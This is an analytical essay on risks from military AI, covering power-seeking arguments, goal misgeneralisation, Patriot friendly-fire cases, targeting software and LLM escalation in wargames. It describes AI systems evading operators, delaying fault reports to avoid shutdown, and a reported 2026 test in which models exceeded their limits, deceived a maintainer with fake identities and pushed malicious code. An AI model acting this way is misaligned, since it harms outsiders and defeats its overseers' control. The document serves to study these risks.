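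A system can score well in training and still have the wrong aim, because different aims can earn the same score. Suppose a system that directs strike drones practises in exercises where the recall order always comes after the drones have destroyed the last enemy vehicle. In these exercises, a system that aims to obey recall orders would behave the same as one that aims to destroy every vehicle. But if a ceasefire led the commander to recall the drones while half the vehicles were still moving, the first system would call off the attack and the second would have a reason to continue it.

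Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from an ordinary failure in unfamiliar conditions because the system keeps its skills. It still navigates, avoids fire and coordinates its drones, but it pursues an aim the commander has just cancelled. Engineers would not expose the problem by running more tests in the same kind of exercise.

A system can also develop unwanted goals while pursuing a goal that people gave it. These are instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with something else. Suppose a commander orders an AI system to keep a mountain pass closed with drones. Spare drones would help, so the system asks for more than it needs. Staying switched on would help too, so it delays reporting a software fault, because engineers would take it offline for repairs. It could do this without any survival instinct, as long as it can work out that it can't keep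 the pass closed while it is offline.

### The instrumental argument

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom turned this observation about means into an influential argument that misaligned AI would try to take power from people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend a version of it, although they also argue that aligning AI can make misuse easier. The argument goes roughly like this:

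1. An AI system has a final goal that its designers and users do not want.
2. For most final goals, a system is more likely to succeed if it has more power and resources, and if nobody can switch it off or change its goal.
3. The system can work this out and acts on it.
4. The system is capable enough to overpower humanity, at little cost to its goal.
5. Therefore it will try to overpower humanity, and will probably succeed.

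The premise about overpowering humanity excludes every weapon that now exists. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are writing about hypothetical AI that surpasses people in virtually all cognitive abilities. A system that directs drones along one stretch of a front is nothing like that. But a more modest conclusion requires much less. A system that can plan has a reason to evade its own operators whenever evasion would help with its goal and cost it little. In symbols, it has a reason to evade control if

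q − p > c

where p is its chance of success if it accepts the operators' control, q is its chance if it gets free of that control, and c is what it expects to lose by trying, for instance because the operators notice and shut it down.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) disputes how much a system would gain from extreme power. Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Having fifty drones rather than five may well help the system close the pass, but it doesn't follow that seizing the army's whole stock would help compared with having fifty. Seizing the stock also has a drawback, since the army would fight back. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give another reason for doubt. A specialised action often achieves more than a general one, so the system might do better to study the enemy's supply routes than to gather power.

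They have three replies. First, a sufficiently superior AI would find it easy to overpower people, so it would give up little and gain a great deal by doing so. Second, developers have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space, and extreme power helps more than moderate power in achieving such goals. Third, a system can do more than one thing. People know that water matters most for staying alive, and they still look after their health in less important ways.

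For weapons, the reply about cost is weak because it assumes a superiority that a weapon would lack. The reply about open-ended goals depends on the order, since "keep this airspace clear" has no end but "destroy these two bridges by Friday" does. Even a carefully limited order may not help if the system has learned a different aim, as in the ceasefire example, where the learned aim had no limit. Sharadin's objection is strongest against the claim that AI would seek extreme power, and weaker against small acts of evasion. A system that delays a fault report makes a definite gain, a few more days of operation, over the obvious alternative of reporting the fault.

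Another objection is that AI systems may not have a final goal. Training by trial and reward might instead produce many local habits, each triggered by a particular situation. A swarm might learn to scatter when it loses a drone, climb when it meets jamming and turn back when its batteries run low. If no overall aim lay behind these habits, the swarm would have no reason to seek power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a network trained by reward can still develop planning, and that developers will want it to because planning is so useful. They also think habits alone could be dangerous. Training keeps the habits that earned points, so if recall orders tended to cost a swarm points, it might acquire a habit of drifting out of radio range. They cite a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. But that result applies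 to systems that maximise reward perfectly, and a trained system may fall far short of that.

The reply about planning is convincing for general AI models, which developers do train to plan, but it has little bearing on a swarm that runs on simple rules. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that systems with closed-ended goals or that run on local habits may be less inclined to seek extreme power. They call the instrumental argument credible but think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

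They also offer a reason for concern that doesn't depend on the argument. If astronomers learned that extraterrestrials able to enslave or annihilate humanity were on their way, few people would be reassured to hear that every theory about what the extraterrestrials wanted was flawed. The analogy is fair for an AI that could overpower everyone, but less relevant to a weapon that a technician can unplug.

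### Which weapons could have goals of their own

A homing munition can't plan. It persists in the sense that it corrects its course when the target moves, but it can't choose any action except steering. A drone that picks its own targets still has no more ways to pursue them than a homing munition does.

| System | What it works out for itself | What it can do about an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Homing munition | How to reach a target | Steer |
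| Drone that chooses its own targets | Which object matches its profile, and how to reach it | Search again or change course, within fixed rules |
| Swarm on fixed rules | Which drone attacks what | React in ways that may surprise its users, without a plan |
| General AI model that plans missions | Which targets matter, in what order, and with which forces | Change the plan, or change what it tells the people who approve it |
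| General AI model that directs a swarm | The same, and it gives the orders itself | Change the plan and carry it out before anyone has read it |

In *The Strategic Robot Problem*, the political scientist Heather Roff (2014) saw early that the important step is deciding what to attack, at a time when most of the debate was about whether a robot could tell a civilian from a soldier. Staff officers turn the aims of a campaign into military objectives, and those objectives into lists of targets. Roff argued that the ability to draw up such lists is "inherently strategic", and that a machine with that ability would undermine the chain of command and make the humans in it redundant.

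Roff was concerned about command and did not claim that machines would develop aims of their own. But the step Roff identified, from working through a target list to writing one, is close to the one that matters here. A weapon that works through a list needs only to recognise targets, while a system that writes the list has to judge which targets would bring victory closer. A system that can work out how to achieve a goal can also do so for the wrong goal. The two steps aren't identical, because a simple program can also write a target list, for example by ranking buildings by the number of radio signals coming from them. A bad ranking will produce bad lists, but the program won't work around an officer who rejects them.

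Software that crosses Roff's line already exists in prototype. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) cite COA-GPT, a system that uses a language model to draft and refine military plans within minutes. As long as officers read those plans and issue the orders themselves, an unwanted goal in the planner can do harm only if they fail to notice its influence on the plans. If the planner sends orders directly to a swarm, the two together form an autonomous weapon that can plan.

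### The drone that "killed" its operator

The most famous story of a weapon turning on its operator describes events that never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, he described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final instruction. In his account, training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, and it attacked the operator for refusing permission. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

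The programmer Simon Willison (2023) preserved the Society's original wording, in which the AI decided that the refusals "were interfering with its higher mission". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the story spread widely online before the Society added a correction on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he had misspoken. The simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, and the Air Force had never tested weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. The military news site TWZ also quotes Hamilton defending the story on the grounds that nobody needed to run the experiment "in order to realize that this is a plausible outcome".

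The story is therefore no evidence of how drones behave, but simple arithmetic shows why people found it believable. Suppose the drone earns ten points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator refuses permission for three sites in every ten. A drone that obeys averages seven points per site, while one that kills the operator averages ten. A thousand-point penalty for killing the operator rules that out, but a drone that destroys the tower still averages ten. The designers could penalize that too, and would then have to think of the antenna, the power supply and everything else that connects the operator to the drone.

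All of this assumes that the drone may fire when it receives no instruction. If each attack requires a positive "go", destroying the tower leaves the drone unable to get permission or earn points, so it has a strong incentive to protect the link. Requiring a "go" is a much more reliable fix than a growing list of penalties. But armed forces give it up when they want drones that keep attacking after jamming has cut the link, because a drone that may attack without contact can gain points by cutting the link itself.

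The drone in the story also has to connect the refusals with a person, the person with a tower, and the tower's destruction with a higher score. A system could learn these connections if its simulator let it attack an operator and a tower, and it happened to do so. A general AI model could work them out without practice. Software that only matches camera images to pictures of missile launchers could not learn them or work them out.

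### What AI models did in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the 122 runs a model took unauthorised action on the internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

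Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty set-up made the task look impossible within the model's limits, but the model also broke those limits in runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, and had not told the models to avoid deceiving people.

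*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) followed up by examining what the model had understood. The investigators replayed the episode in simulation, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Given enough of this evidence, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still continued the attack in every replay, even with the most evidence the investigators tried. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

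The model often justified itself by writing that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid inference in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task. They also suggest that the model's training in good behaviour may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

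Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 0% to 8%. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may behave differently on a real network. The newer Anthropic models seldom or never attacked, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. The investigators could not tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains it.

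Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and counted unauthorised actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already identified two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The company had also found four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests that a partner had misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as severe. But the search first selected transcripts with signs of internet access, so it could not show how often models misbehaved in sealed environments where they could not harm anyone real.

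Models from other companies have also exceeded their limits. In AISI's July test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unauthorised actions, both in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the rest. Järviniemi and colleagues cite separate incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

It isn't obvious that any of this counts as autonomous goal-seeking. AISI's testers gave Mythos 5 its final goal, which was to solve the challenge. Nobody gave it the goal of getting malicious code past a stranger, which it adopted as a means of solving the challenge. AISI (2026) treats the episode as a failure of alignment because it defines alignment as reliably acting as intended, including within the limits people have set. On that definition, the July test is good evidence that a system can adopt instrumental goals and pursue them against its users' wishes, but it is not evidence that the model had a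 lasting ambition of its own, and the investigators did not conclude that it had one.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

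Anthropic's own argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on what its models cannot do, starting with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

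### What carries over to weapons

The evidence applies best to a general AI model that plans missions or directs a swarm, because a military task would put it under similar pressure. The models had a hard objective, some freedom in how to reach it, and long periods of work without supervision. Planning a campaign involves all of these conditions, plus an enemy who keeps blocking the permitted ways to reach the objective. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules.

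Mythos 5's answers did not match its actions, which suggests that questioning a planning system is not a reliable way to decide whether to approve it. An examiner could ask whether a strike on a certain village would be unlawful, get the right answer, and still see the system plan the strike in the middle of a long operation. The belief that real people were simulated is also worrying, because a military planning system would do nearly all its practice in simulated wars, where the villagers are not real. If it is inclined to believe whatever lets the mission go on, it could conclude that the villagers in a real war are simulated too.

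The model also attacked three times in 25 replays despite an instruction not to, but this result is harder to interpret. The investigators put the instruction in a summary of the earlier work the model was continuing, whereas a commander would normally give a limit as a direct order, which a model might follow more reliably. But new limits in war often arrive halfway through a mission, and a system on a long task may keep them in a similar summary.

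In the July test, a model left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind, though nobody had set them up as a team. Engineers who test a swarm's units one at a time could miss this kind of behaviour.

None of this evidence applies to a drone with only a small recognition program. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity challenges and make no claim about other settings. The percentages can't be applied to weapons either, because they come from tests with safeguards off, in scenarios that the investigators wrote to bring out one kind of misconduct. No one has published a comparable test of a model in command of weapons. A planner with access only to maps and a fleet of drones would also have fewer ways to misbehave than a model with access to the whole internet, though each of those ways could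 be deadlier.

### Are physical weapons easier to contain than software?

Dubber and Lazar think the attention to armed robots is misplaced. A physical weapon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so a rogue one can do only so much damage before it runs out. They compare it to an industrial accident. The greater danger, in their view, comes from what they call military AI cyber agents, which would plan and carry out attacks on computer networks by themselves. Such an agent could copy itself to machines around the world, and defenders would have to find every copy. (It might also break into weapons that were under proper control.)

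They support the claim by comparing the two environments. A robot has to make sense of mud, smoke and camouflage, while data on a network comes with labels in a standard format. Even crude programs do well on networks. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 could not adapt and were only a few hundred kilobytes each, but together they did more than $14 billion of damage.

The argument is sound for a single drone. A small battery-powered drone comes down within the hour, and most carry one explosive charge. The argument is less convincing for a large number of drones. If 75% were lost, which is Choussat's figure, and each of the rest killed one person, 4,000 drones would kill 1,000 people on their first flight, before anyone had to recharge a battery. Drones of one type also run the same software, so an unwanted goal in that software would be in all of them. The case to plan for is therefore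 many rogue drones rather than one.

Cutting off a weapon's supplies can contain it, but somebody has to decide to do so. An army will quickly stop arming drones that fire on its own troops. It may keep arming a system that reports excellent results, as a system would if it had learned to pursue good reports. Some weapons need no supplies. A landmine can kill decades after the army that laid it has left, and a drone that lies in wait on the ground uses far less power than one in the air.

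A model capable of planning an operation is easier to contain than a worm like WannaCry, because it is far larger and needs specialised chips. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model on one rack in a data centre is as fragile as any single armed robot. They also concede that a model spread over many distant machines would run slowly and need a lot of bandwidth, although they expect engineers to overcome this within a few years. In the July test, AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised actions had begun three days before the alert.

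The contrast between physical weapons and software also does not hold for the only weapons likely to develop goals of their own. When an AI model directs a swarm of drones, the goal is in the model, which may run on a server far from the fighting. Shooting down the drones leaves the model intact, and the army may connect it to the next delivery of drones. But the model, like a coup leader with drones, still depends on technicians to prepare them, and the technicians can refuse. Armed forces that automate this work to save labour will lose that protection.

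## Harm that is neither misuse nor goal-seeking

Automated weapons and targeting software have already contributed to deaths that nobody intended. If policymakers considered only whether to put deliberate misuse or goal-seeking machines first, they would overlook those deaths and the risk of a war that neither side wants.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on its author's more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

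On 23 March, as a British Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains the mistake. The Patriot's computer recognised missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning.

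The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace around them. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry found they had followed procedure.

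Commanders now wanted a second check before each shot. Hawley writes that they left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the missile homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

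A person therefore decided to shoot at the Tornado, relying on a machine's wrong classification. In the F/A-18 case, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to attack because of the precaution that commanders had added after the first accident.

The Patriot's record looks good or bad depending on what one counts. According to the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005), Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the system shot down only one friendly flight in 20,000. But two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Both figures are right, because there were so few enemy missiles among so many friendly flights:

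share of shots at friends = wrong shots ÷ (wrong shots + enemy missiles engaged) = 2 ÷ (2 + 9) = 18%

If Iraq had fired 100 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2%. The Board similarly wrote that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. A test-range error rate is therefore of little use for predicting what share of a weapon's victims will be hit by mistake, unless one also knows how many real targets the weapon will meet.

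The Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the one moment it errs. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the failures to the way the Army bought the software. The contractor, Raytheon, put off getting user feedback until development was almost complete, when changing the design was too costly. Tests had already shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had fixed the problem or taught crews about it. This explanation is convincing for the Tornado but less so for the F/A-18, since Ding accepts that engineers would have struggled to foresee the false track.

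Malfunctions can also kill by preventing a weapon from firing. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot system failed to fire at an Iraqi missile because of a timing error that grew the longer its computer ran. The missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Ding notes that specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

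### When people trust the machine's advice

The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a machine's classification, and people can also trust software that has no weapon attached. In the two best-known cases, the software only recommends targets to people, so neither system is an autonomous weapon.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed a system called Lavender that the Israeli army had used in Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), it gave almost everyone in the territory a score from one to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Intelligence officers told Abraham that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. According to the extract in Longreads (2024),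 one officer said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male.

If 90% accuracy means that one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who were not militants. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. A hundred officers could have spent an hour on every name and finished in a little over nine weeks. The speed of the review was therefore largely a choice about how many officers to assign and how long to wait.

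The Israeli military says that the software only advises and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). That can be true even if the decision takes 20 seconds, and if it is, over-trust can't be the whole explanation. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Abraham described a second system, "Where's Daddy?", that helped the army strike men on the list when they were at home at night with their families. Abraham also described an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, which people chose. An army that knows one name in ten is wrong and attacks anyway is closer to misuse than one that believes the list, although the first army may still not want the wrong people dead.

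The 2026 Iran war brought this kind of software into a much larger air campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's rate works out at one target every 86 seconds. That rate suggests how much checking the campaign required, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams can check targets at the same time and planners may have prepared some of them long before.

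On the first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. The building had once been part of a military site. An American analyst noticed the change of use in 2019 and recorded it, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

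The Pentagon has not published its review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials listed old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline overstates this finding, in which AI is one factor among several. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) cites US media reports that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, these staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

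Other reports point to human failures rather than the software. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and the article notes that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that, for the sake of "expediency", officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts. If so, officials seem to have ignored the software's warnings rather than trusted it too much. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that the people responsible could hardly deny accepting the risk to civilians.

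Over-trust probably contributed to the deaths in Minab, but the stale record could also have misled planners who used no AI. The software's clearest effect was to increase the number of targets, which left less time to examine each one. It is hard to say more, partly because armed forces keep poor records of what the software did. The US military has told Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, that it cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars of early American use of Maven in Somalia, found no evidence that the software had reduced harm to civilians.

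US Central Command has since tightened its targeting checks and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A program that compares new satellite images with old ones might well have detected the school's coloured walls and football pitch. But busy staff could again assume that the checking had been done, this time by the program.

Death counts give a rough idea of how much harm is left out of the choice between misuse and machines with their own goals. The strike on the school killed about as many people in one morning as Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson killed in nine months, by Ukrainian prosecutors' count. No weapon is known to have killed anyone in pursuit of its own goal. Neither the strike nor the drone attacks involved an autonomous weapon, so the comparison is better evidence about military technology in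 general than about autonomous weapons.

### Escalation between fast systems

Two weapons can each do exactly what their owners want and still start a fight that neither owner wants. Suppose two countries keep drone fleets on either side of a border, and each has programmed its fleet to answer any attack at once. Wind blows one of country A's drones across the line, and B's fleet shoots it down. A's fleet retaliates, and B's fleet answers that. Let a be the number of drones A sends for each one that B has just sent, and b the number B sends for each of A's. Every full round then multiplies the size of the attacks by a × b, so the fighting grows whenever

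a × b > 1

Suppose A's commanders chose a restrained 0.9 and B's chose a firm 1.6, giving a product of 1.44. If the first attack involves two drones and a round takes 20 seconds, an attack involves more than 1,000 drones after six minutes, before most governments could reach their leaders by phone. A's commanders understood their own weapons perfectly but could not have predicted this, because B keeps its setting secret.

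Aguirre's 2020 essay explains why armies would make this worse on purpose. An army wants to know what its own weapon will do, but when the weapon fights other autonomous weapons, the enemy can exploit anything predictable about it. The army therefore has a reason to let the weapon improvise, even though simple rules would make it easier to understand. Each side also wants to react faster than the other. Aguirre concludes that such weapons will respond to one another in ways nobody can foresee, too fast for people to intervene, and that each army will see restraint as a weakness.

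An army can escape part of this dilemma by making only some of a weapon's behavior predictable. A drone could choose its evasive turns at random and still have a fixed rule never to cross a certain river. An enemy who discovers the rule can shelter behind the river, and an army that is losing will be tempted to abandon the rule. Still, such limits can stop a chain of retaliation at a known point, and they don't depend on a person reacting in time.

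Automated systems have already driven one another to extremes in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, trading programs in the United States reacted to each other's sales, and the Dow Jones index fell by hundreds of points within minutes. An automatic five-second pause on a Chicago futures exchange helped to end the fall, and prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. If two armies' autonomous weapons escalated a conflict in this way, no higher authority could pause the fighting, and the deaths and destruction could not be undone.

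The 2003 invasion of Iraq provided a small example, with a human on one side. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, as Ding and the Defense Science Board describe. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange ended there because both sides belonged to the same coalition and could talk. No war is known to have begun because autonomous weapons reacted to one another, but few tense borders yet have such weapons on both sides.

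Aguirre's essay also estimates what is at stake. It takes the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades as somewhere between 0.5% and 20%, and the deaths in the first year as 1 to 7 billion. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, the expected number of extra deaths would be

deaths in a nuclear war × chance of the war × 0.1

which comes to between about 500,000 and 150 million. Even the low figure is five times the imagined drone massacre of 100,000 people. But the increase of a tenth is an assumption, and nothing in the calculation supports it. The sum shows that a small effect on the risk of nuclear war would matter more than almost anything else these weapons could do, if there is such an effect.

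### What language models do in simulated crises

Leaders in a crisis may also ask AI models for advice, and that advice could push them to escalate. AI models already inform some military decisions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude was part of the Maven system that suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war.

Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi, Anka Reuel and colleagues ran an early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had eight copies of the same model play eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. They ran each of five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base) ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated, often in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps, and they tended to build up arms even when the scenario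 began without conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4-Base chose the most violent actions, but it lacked the safety training companies give models before release.

Those models are now outdated. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026): GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear power in a crisis against another country. Every pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games in all. On each turn a model announced what it intended and then chose what to do, so it could bluff. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose to make concessions or surrender, although they sometimes reduced the violence.

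GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. An examiner who saw only the open-ended games would have thought it cautious.

The 95% figure is not the chance that a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and the games are not independent evidence about 21 different crises. The models chose from a ladder of actions that led up to nuclear war, which may have encouraged them to escalate, and random accidents in the game sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen. No people played the same games for comparison. The models may also have treated the crisis as fiction, in which case their choices reflect their predictions about how such stories go. Their newer successors may behave differently.

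The two studies used different games, so their results can't be combined into a trend. In both, models escalated without anyone asking them to start a war. A model that plays a national leader and tries to win is following its instructions, though it may give too little weight to the danger of nuclear war. A government that trusted its advice too much could end up in a war without the model malfunctioning or disobeying.

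### Causes that lie in the situation

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe called this kind of problem "structural risk" in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay for Lawfare. They argued that people usually sort AI's dangers into misuse and accidents, which draws attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who acted badly or the system that failed. This hides structural risk, which comes from the way a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts, and from pressures such as competition that shape how people build and use it.

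Nuclear deterrence is their clearest example. A country feels safe from a first strike as long as it can hide enough missiles to hit back. If better sensors and AI make it possible to find those missiles, the country might disperse them, give local commanders permission to launch, or fire early in a crisis for fear of losing them. This raises the risk of war, even though the sensors work properly and their owner may never intend to attack.

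Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They deliberately assume that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. They worry that a government that can fight without losing its own soldiers faces less political backlash for starting a war. Strong states might attack weak ones more often, and rivals might risk small clashes that grow. The victims might turn to terrorism because they can no longer deter an attacker by killing its soldiers in battle. On this argument, better engineering makes the problem worse, since a more capable weapon replaces more soldiers.

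The argument depends on how much the fear of casualties restrains governments now. It restrains some, but Russia has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine. Machines might also make some crises safer, because a government that loses a drone is under less pressure to retaliate than one that loses a pilot.

A sceptic can reply that structural causes such as competition never kill anyone by themselves. Somebody orders an attack, a sensor misreads an aircraft or a model gives bad advice, and policy has to address those acts and failures because rules can forbid them or engineers can fix them. Blaming structure can also excuse people too easily. The tempo of the campaign and the cuts in staff were part of the situation at Minab, but officials had chosen both.

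The reply is right that structural risk is not another kind of event to count alongside misuse and malfunction, since adding up the deaths from all three would count some of them twice. But that doesn't mean policy should deal only with the final act. If a tense border has 20 different things that could each set off a war, each with a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. Eliminating one of the 20 lowers that chance only to about 17%. If the two governments instead slow their automatic responses, so that each incident is half as likely to lead to war, it falls to about 10%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why fixing the last failure, as the Army tried to do after the Tornado, can leave most of the danger in place.

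## How guarding against one danger can worsen the other

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders took a precaution that helped cause the next accident. Safeguards against deliberate misuse can also conflict with safeguards against machines with their own goals. A weapon that always obeys will carry out an atrocity if its commander orders one, but allowing it to refuse means letting it judge its orders, and it may judge them wrongly.

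### Should a weapon be able to refuse an order?

Aguirre raised this dilemma in the 2020 essay on autonomous weapons. Engineers who make "insubordination" possible risk building intelligent weapons that nobody can correct. Making it impossible removes a barrier to atrocities, since soldiers sometimes refuse to commit them. Aguirre counted this dilemma among the reasons why letting machines decide to kill is "a deep moral error", though not as the most important problem in terms of lives.

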